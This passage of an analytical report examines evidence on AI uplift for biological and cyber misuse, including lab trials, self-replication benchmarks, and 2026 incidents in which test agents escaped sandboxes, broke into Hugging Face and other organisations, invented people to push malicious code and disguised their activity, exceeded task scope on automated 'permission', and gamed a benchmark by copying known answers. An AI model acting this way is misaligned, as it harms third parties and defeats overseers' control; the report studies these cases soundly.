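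Models seemed to help people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones.

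Some participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why nine completions settle so little

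Only nine people completed the core sequence. If three more people with models had done so, their group's completion rate would have been 9.1%, and higher than the other group's instead of lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

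A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a doubling in the completion rate. Suppose that 4% of novices could complete the sequence with the internet alone and that models raised this to 8%. We would expect about three completions in the internet group and six in the group with models, but by chance the group with models would do no better about 18% of the time.

The researchers had planned for many more completions, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Given the rate observed in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

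A statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and people, estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

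The combined estimate is more informative than a comparison of four people with five, but the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished. It also assumes that results on easier tasks help predict results on harder ones. The evidence therefore favors a modest benefit from models of that period, though no benefit and a doubling both remain possible. A tenfold improvement looks unlikely, at least under the conditions of the trial.

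Those conditions differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to acquire materials or set one up. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one continuous project. But a determined attacker might spend months learning to use models well, or use software that other people had built around them. METR's article, by one of the trial's organizers, concludes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

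### AISI's laboratory studies

AISI seems to have had a more worrying result. Its Trends Report says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no success rates or results for a comparison group.

Both findings can be true, because AISI's statement establishes that success with a model is possible, while the trial by Hong and colleagues measured how much a model adds. In the trial, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded at growing cells, so one could say that novices succeeded at a hard task with a model's help. But 42 of the 76 people without a model also succeeded.

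Results also depend on the task and the outcome measured. More novices will succeed in a study that tests one difficult procedure than in one that requires three in a row. AISI's participants may also have had clearer instructions, more guidance, or newer models that made fewer of the mistakes that hindered participants in Cambridge.

The link AISI found between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret. Heavier use may have helped people succeed, but people whose experiments are going well also have more steps left to ask about, and persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success at growing cells, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

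A trial with current models would help settle this, but by early December 2026 there seemed to be no published randomized laboratory trial with models released that year. According to METR's article, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. The article proposes a new trial about every six months and describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. Until someone runs one, the low completion rate can't be taken as evidence about the models people use now.

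### Can an agent rebuild a biological design tool?

Biological design tools could matter as well as language models. These tools are AI models trained on biological or chemical data to predict or design molecules such as proteins. RAND notes that they usually take specialized expertise to operate, which keeps non-experts from misusing them, but that agents built on language models may weaken this barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, also warns that agents may coordinate several such tools across a whole research project.

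Some developers keep their tools' code private, partly to prevent misuse. That protects little if an AI agent can rebuild a tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested whether agents could do this with three general scientific tools.

The agents received the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that describes the tool. They had no internet access. The researchers then compared one selected function of each rebuilt tool with the original. The table gives average scores with the full paper, where 100% means that the agent's version matched the original on the chosen measure:

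| Original tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed tool for designing molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 22.8% | 99.6% (copied known structures) | 0% | 18.2% |

An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Scores above 100% don't show that the agents built better tools, because the agents were working toward a single measure that the original developers had less reason to maximize. For the closed tool, that measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which need not do anything useful or harmful in the body.

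No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by returning known protein structures instead of training a model to design new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but almost all their designs lacked a common structural element that RFdiffusion3's designs contain. The time limit may have made the task impossible, since even the original training code scored zero after 12 hours on the same hardware.

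Some of the successes may be due to agents recalling details from their training. An automated check found signs of such recall in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, compared with three of 24 for the closed tool. This may be why agents with only the abstract still averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN, against 92.2% with the full paper. A new tool that was not in any language model's training data might be harder to rebuild.

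The results suggest that hiding code may not be enough to control a simple tool. But the researchers gave the agents the training data, which an outsider might not have, so restricting sensitive data could be a stronger safeguard. AISI's companion post on protein models found that filtering data before training worked well, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. Even a perfectly rebuilt tool would only produce a design, and someone would still have to make the molecule and test whether it works.

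### Is knowledge the scarce input?

The people most worried by the scores believe that a lack of expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological attacks. The computer-based study agrees, and argues that models are increasing the number of people who could attempt serious misuse. If enough people try, a low success rate for each may not be very reassuring. Nearly 90% of the study's participants who had access to models gave no sign that safeguards had made the work difficult.

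The opposing view is that knowledge was never the main obstacle, because materials, practical skill and organization are scarcer. The laboratory trial gives this view some support. Participants had a working laboratory, free materials and weeks of paid time, and one group had models without biology filters, yet only 6% completed the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to assemble all of this without attracting attention, and then manage production and delivery.

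But five people completed the sequence using only the internet, so the need for practical skill is not an absolute barrier either. Models also helped most with getting people started and through the early steps, where knowledge mattered most. A novice who gets further before failing may need less expert help to finish, or may finish if given more time.

Forecasters seem to expect a large effect in the laboratory to produce a smaller one outside it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The same forecasters had greatly overestimated how many participants would finish the 2025 trial, but their prediction would make sense if knowledge and laboratory skill were only some of the obstacles.

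The scarce input also depends on the attacker. A novice lacks almost everything, so better advice removes only one of many obstacles. A trained biologist already has the manual skill and perhaps access to a laboratory, and might need help only with an unfamiliar method. The same advice could then determine whether the biologist's attack succeeds, even though it would improve the biologist's test scores less than a novice's.

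METR's article cautions that the 2025 trial addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trial therefore can't rule out a serious risk from skilled groups. Studies of expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. No laboratory trial of expert teams appears to be public, even though experts might gain the most dangerous abilities from a model.

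## What do tests of autonomy, and agents that left their test environments, add?

A novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, whatever a model advises. In a cyberattack, a model can do the work itself, and this matters because skilled labor often limits how many attacks a group can carry out. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work. A criminal who works 1,600 hours a year can carry out 16 of them. If an agent does 90 of the 100 hours, the same criminal can carry out 160, and if it does 99 hours, 1,600. An agent that does a share a of the work multiplies the number of attacks per person by

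1 / (1 − a)

The 1,600 attacks don't have to be any better than the original 16. The last few hours of human work matter most, since going from 90% to 99% autonomy multiplies the number of attacks by ten, as much as going from none to 90%. Who can attack depends on what the remaining hour involves. An attacker still needs an expert if someone has to rescue the agent when it gets stuck, but almost anyone could attack if they only have to pick a target and pay the bill.

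At the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 1,600 attacks would cost about $269,000. Help Net Security puts the median run at 73.1 million tokens, so the attacks would also use about 117 billion tokens. The developer of a closed model might well notice a customer using that many.

### METR's software horizons

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon for software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last row of the table comes from METR's November 2026 update, which uses a different set of tasks.

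| Model | Released | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could not estimate its time horizon precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artifact. In June, METR had a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating (METR, 2026).

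METR responded with harder tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and concentrates on skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. The table gives a similar rate, with 3.7 doublings in the 13 months from GPT-5's three hours to a 40-hour week, or one every three and a half months. The agreement is only approximate because METR changed its tasks in between, and the lengths of the added tasks appear to be at least partly estimates.

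Models did poorly on some of the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are unsurprisingly better at tasks such as coding and mathematics, because training works best when a computer can check the answer.

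*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, goes further, claiming that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks that models can handle. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. It reports that the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The essay attributes the overstatement to benchmarks made of tasks that a computer can grade, which leave out the messiness of real work.

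With a week-long software horizon, an agent could plausibly build attack tools, repair them when they fail and keep track of a long project. The horizon is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a defended network, because METR's software tasks have no opponent and failed attempts don't alert anyone. Agents' weak judgment may hinder attackers less than researchers, since an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in. But choosing a victim worth attacking, deciding when to stop and negotiating a payment all require judgment, and humans would probably still have to do them for now.

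### Can a model copy itself and keep running?

RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, has 20 evaluations. AISI reports a trend for 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The trend leaves out the other nine evaluations, so scores on the whole benchmark may have risen more or less than this.

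Models did best at the early stages, such as buying computing power and raising money, but struggled at the later stages of copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. Average scores understate the effect of these late failures. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two late ones averages 55%, but completes all four in a row less than 6% of the time. It would also have to stay undetected throughout. In 2025, AISI considered success under real conditions unlikely and noted that its tasks were simplified. It had seen no model try to replicate without being told to, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also reports.

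These skills are relevant even if no model ever copies itself, because they overlap with the skills needed to run an attacker's infrastructure, which most cyber tests leave out.

AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no newer RepliBench scores, so the 60% figure is more than a year old. Two other cases suggest that the later stages may now be easier for models than they were in 2025, though neither involved self-replication. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Agents also maintained access to outside machines during the break-in at Hugging Face, described below.

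### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several models left their test environments and got into other people's systems. These unplanned cases provide evidence that is unavailable from a simulated network.

The most serious known case began in July during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, according to Observator News' *OpenAI a vrut să afle cum doi dintre agenţii lor au "evadat"*. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) notes that OpenAI had restricted the models' network access so that they could connect only to an internal service for software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, left the sandbox and moved through OpenAI's internal systems until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, probably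 had the test answers, so they broke into its production servers and took the information.

Both companies noticed only after the agents had got in. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's security team had separately spotted unusual activity, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Siddik adds that safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's response by blocking analysis of the attack's code. OpenAI later confirmed that other agents had also escaped, but believed they had stayed inside its own network.

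Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported at the end of July that its models had accessed the systems of three real organizations. The cases went back to April, about three months before the report. The models were working in another company's test environment, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet but was connected by mistake. Their instructions described it as an offline simulation. The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* reports that the three cases occurred among thousands of tests.

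Meta disclosed that a similar configuration error in an external test gave one of its models internet access. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts this as one of five cases OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer in which agents reached outside organizations.

AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July, while it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had deliberately allowed internet access and run the models without the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. No agent escaped from the sandbox, since agents could already reach the internet from inside it. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer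 rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. By then the behavior had gone on for up to three days. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The test was partly to blame, because in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that a second independent tester had also found cases in July.

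In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. There may be many more such incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. These episodes were not necessarily break-ins, so their number can't be compared with the number of disclosed cases.

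### What a model can do and what it tends to do

How often such incidents happen depends on three things:

rate of incidents = chance of an opportunity × chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

The first of these depends on the testers, the second is how the model tends to behave when it could overstep, and only the last is capability. Comparing Anthropic's three cases in thousands of tests with AISI's ten in 122 is therefore a poor way to judge which developer's models are more dangerous, because most of Anthropic's tests probably had no open route to the internet, while all of AISI's did.

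AISI's figures allow a better comparison because different models had the same opportunity. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, out of 43 runs with that model (21%), and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In September AISI studied this behavior in a simulation, again with cyber classifiers off, and OpenAI had built its own test after the Hugging Face incident. The results point in opposite directions:

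| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the permitted scope | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | not reported | 48% | 0% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's test of supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others rely on. Because AISI counted completed attacks, its percentages reflect both a model's tendency to attack and its ability to succeed. Astra's 29.2% could mean that it tried in 40% of runs and succeeded in 73% of those, or tried in 90% and succeeded in about a third. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it never tried or that every attempt failed.

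Other details show that the attacks depended on Astra's tendencies as well as its skill. Astra completed such attacks only occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, a change that can't have made it less skilled. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

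OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the fall from 48% to 0% as evidence that the new model is better aligned. Its test measures whether a model goes beyond its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. A model could learn to stay within its limits in those situations and still exceed them in others, which would explain both results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, contrasts the company's claim with independent tests that found scope violations.

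Which result is right hardly matters for misuse. A human attacker supplies the intention, so the attacker needs a model that can carry out an attack and gains little from one that starts attacks unasked. Training can make a model stay within its instructions without reducing its ability to carry out malicious ones. OpenAI likewise treats malicious users and unauthorized action by the model as separate risks with separate safeguards, and the 0% result is relevant only to unauthorized action.

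### Do the skills carry over to real networks?

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that models can attack networks that testers did not build for them. The agents got through real software in which no one had planted a flaw, and reached the production servers of a company with people watching its systems. Anthropic's cases involve three more real organizations.

The evidence is weaker for attacks that depend on deceiving people. AISI's incident is an unusual case in which an agent had to deal with real people. The agent was persistent and inventive, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, but the maintainer still refused the code. This single failure against a careful person doesn't show how an agent would do against thousands of less careful people.

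None of this evidence shows how often agents' attacks succeed. Siddik points out that we can't tell from OpenAI's or Anthropic's record how often such incidents recur. The known cases also overrepresent successes, because people are more likely to notice and disclose a break-in than a failed attempt. Suppose agents attack 100 organizations and get into ten. If nine of the ten successes become public but only nine of the 90 failures do, the success rate among known attacks will be 50%, when the true rate is 10%.

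The targets were also unusual. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, whereas a criminal might choose the organizations with the most money or the weakest defenses. The agents also had advantages that most criminals lack, including unreleased models, disabled safeguards and a developer's computing power, but nobody directed them toward a profitable target or told them to stay hidden. The incidents could therefore look more or less alarming than deliberate attacks with the same models would be. To estimate how often agents would get into ordinary organizations, testers would have to pick consenting organizations at random and publish every success and failure.

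## Does AI's skill at finding software flaws count as offense or defense?

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help either attackers or defenders, since both want to know where software is weak. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got out of their sandbox through a flaw that nobody had known about. If OpenAI's security staff had searched the same software with the same models beforehand, they might have found the flaw.

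The same test result can therefore support opposite claims. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announces tools for defenders, reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 scored about 26%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so someone writing about offensive AI could cite the same figures. Likewise, the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in Irregular's tests are evidence of offensive skill, but Irregular is reporting them to the organizations that can fix them.

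### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

An attacker has to find a suspected flaw, check that it is real and work out how to exploit it. Defenders do much the same at first, because a working exploit shows them which flaws are urgent. The attacker can then use the flaw, while the defenders still have to write a fix, make sure it doesn't break anything, release it and get people to install it.

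OpenAI carried out most of these steps in a large test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the company's agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in Android phones and cloud servers, and found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. The agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines, then built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. They also wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw.

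All the work before the patches would be just as useful to an attacker who already had an account on the target machine. That attacker might need only one of the 948 flaws, and so could spend far less than OpenAI did.

The later steps were much slower. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before they send anything to the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code. They do this with good reason, since 20 of 200 claimed successes in an early run had used a different flaw from the one the agent was assigned. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%, and those patches still had to reach people's phones and servers.

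### How many flaws have the defensive programs fixed?

The most controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI systems had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those. (Older accounts give 77% and 61%, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.)

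*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains what counted as success. To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, which is easier than building a working attack. A patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the program, and the organizers tested it against the crash inputs from all seven teams. The 86% and 68% are combined results, so each system on its own may have scored lower.

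Google's Big Sleep program grew out of the work on Naptime. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database software SQLite, and that the developers had fixed it before the faulty code appeared in an official release. In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, many of them in critical infrastructure.

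Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes the results on a dashboard. As of 2 November, the dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

OpenAI's equivalent program is called Daybreak. OpenAI says the program's tool, Codex Security, scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. The company also says that human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that its software classified another 500,000 as fixed. These figures don't show how serious the flaws were.

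Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, in which security researchers help open-source maintainers. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports 1,995 findings by 25 October, for which the researchers had written 679 patches and maintainers had accepted 466.

| Program | Suspected flaws | Confirmed | Fixed in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | no count | 54 | 43 |
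| Anthropic's open-source work | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
| OpenAI's Linux run, after ten days | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, 948 shown exploitable | 61 |
| Patch the Planet | 1,995 | no separate count | 466 |

None of these figures measures whether patches were installed. Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed, and OpenAI acknowledges that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone".

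### Why do so few findings become fixes?

Open-source maintainers can't keep up with the reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the dashboard's figures from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws per day, while maintainers fixed about three. The number of reports without a known fix grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

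Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox went from receiving about nine messages a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Many projects also rely on very few developers. OpenAI cites research that found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

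Some reports will never lead to a fix because they are wrong, duplicate another report or describe a bug that the maintainers don't consider a security problem. The security company VulnCheck emphasizes this in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's review firms confirmed 94% of what they examined. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the firms also count duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, and because curl is only one project.

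VulnCheck counts 217 fixes in the detailed public list behind Anthropic's dashboard, but the dashboard shows 629, so even the number of released fixes is uncertain by a factor of almost three. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had criticized Anthropic for releasing too little detail and expecting outsiders to trust it.

But the public list leaves out some of the best defensive results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own software without announcing them. Companies that own their code can also work faster than volunteers. Customers of another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

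VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. The number could equally be low because people installed the fixes in time or because other attacks went unnoticed, so it is weak evidence of which side has benefited more.

Faster patching has its own risks. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, found that more than 130 accepted changes introduced 21 new faults, or roughly one for every six changes. Sixteen affected how the software worked, though none broke a security protection. This rate helps explain why companies test patches before installing them.

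### How much does better discovery help?

A simple model shows how discovery and installation combine. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Let d be the share of the flaws attackers can find that defenders also find, and i the share of installations that get the fix in time. Then

exposure that remains = 1 − d × i

| Defenders find | Installations patched in time | Exposure that remains |
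|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 46% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% |

Finding every flaw would remove only another six percentage points of exposure, while better patching would remove 27. These figures also depend on maintainers writing a fix for every flaw defenders find. If maintainers fix only half, defenders who find 90% of the flaws and patch 60% of installations still leave 73% of the exposure.

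The share of flaws left open can also fall while the number rises. Suppose attackers could once find 100 flaws, and defenders found half of those and patched them on 60% of installations. The average machine would have 70 open flaws. If better models let attackers find 300 flaws and defenders find 90% of them, with the same patching rate, the average machine would have 138 open flaws, or 46% of the total. It would be more exposed than before, even though defenders had improved a great deal.

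The percentages may also understate the danger to a single machine, because an attacker may need only one open flaw. If a machine has ten flaws and each has an independent 19% chance of remaining open, there is about an 88% chance that at least one does. In practice the chances are not independent, because some owners install every update and others install none. This leaves fewer machines exposed but makes those that are exposed easy targets.

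### Who gets there first?

Defenders have several advantages in finding flaws. A company has the source code of its own products, which outsiders usually lack, although models that can analyze finished programs make this less important. Some defenders also get the strongest models before the public does. Only the developer can search new code before anyone else runs it. A flaw fixed before release, like the one Big Sleep found in SQLite, never needs a patch on users' machines, so i is effectively 100% in the model above. OpenAI and Anthropic both promote their tools for this kind of check.

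Anyone can read open-source code, so defenders have to search it before attackers do. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes a start-up executive with a hobbyist's interest in security who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in code used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The model found a severe one in two hours. The maintainers have since fixed it, and no known attack used it. The executive knew where to look because he had found a flaw in the same code years earlier, but a criminal could have made a similar request to a model without safeguards.

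Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare a program before and after an update to see what changed and then attack machines that haven't been updated. Researchers typically wait to publish details of a flaw until 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch is available. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview greatly shorten the time needed to find and exploit flaws, which makes any delay in patching more dangerous.

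Careful coordination can reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Calif, a security firm, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Maintainers, security companies and OpenAI worked on the flaw for two months and prepared protections before announcing it. That much preparation is realistic for a few critical flaws, but probably not for thousands.

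Flaws in old software are harder to fix. Many companies keep using old versions because an upgrade might break something, so developers have to adapt each fix to those versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a commercial service that does this. Some equipment no longer gets updates because its manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting it. Owners can isolate or replace such equipment, but finding more of its flaws mainly helps attackers.

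### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find, and defenders could eventually remove nearly all of them. Anthropic hopes that AI will give defenders a permanent advantage.

But developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. If a project gains 100 flaws a month and its developers fix 20% of the existing ones each month, the number settles at 500 (100 / 0.2). Fixing half of them each month would bring it down to 200. If AI helps the developers write twice as much code with as many flaws per line, these totals double to 1,000 and 400.

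Firefox shows that flaws can keep turning up after a thorough search. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the browser in the spring of 2026, yet Fernholz reports that OpenAI's newer cybersecurity model found another 81 in the autumn. Some may be in new code, and the earlier search may have missed others.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued more generally in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can favor attackers at first and defenders later. When neither side finds many flaws, a better search mostly turns up flaws the other side doesn't know about, which attackers can exploit. The advantage can shift to defenders once both sides find nearly every flaw, because few remain that only the attackers know.

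A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. If a share i of machines gets each fix in time, the average number of flaws that attackers can use on a machine is

100 × p × (1 − p × i)

| Share that each side finds | Every machine patched | 90% patched | 60% patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 35 |
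| 90% | 9 | 17 | 41 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 40 |

With perfect patching, attackers gain up to the halfway point and then lose everything they gained. When only 60% of machines get the fix, attackers keep almost all of their gains. The later shift toward defenders therefore depends on how well fixes spread as well as how many flaws defenders find.

The table may be too pessimistic, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws. Another security company, Wiz, found the PHP flaw independently. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. This overlap means fewer of the attackers' discoveries will be new to defenders. But attackers may also already know about many of the flaws that maintainers haven't released fixes for.

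The table also assumes that both sides search equally hard, which others dispute. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can profit even if very few attempts succeed, because an agent can cheaply try thousands of targets. The paper predicts that attacks will spread to small, poorly maintained systems that were never worth a skilled person's time. Few defenders will search those systems for flaws. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need offensive AI of their own to anticipate attacks, which is another reason to want high discovery scores.

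### An early contest between attack and defense

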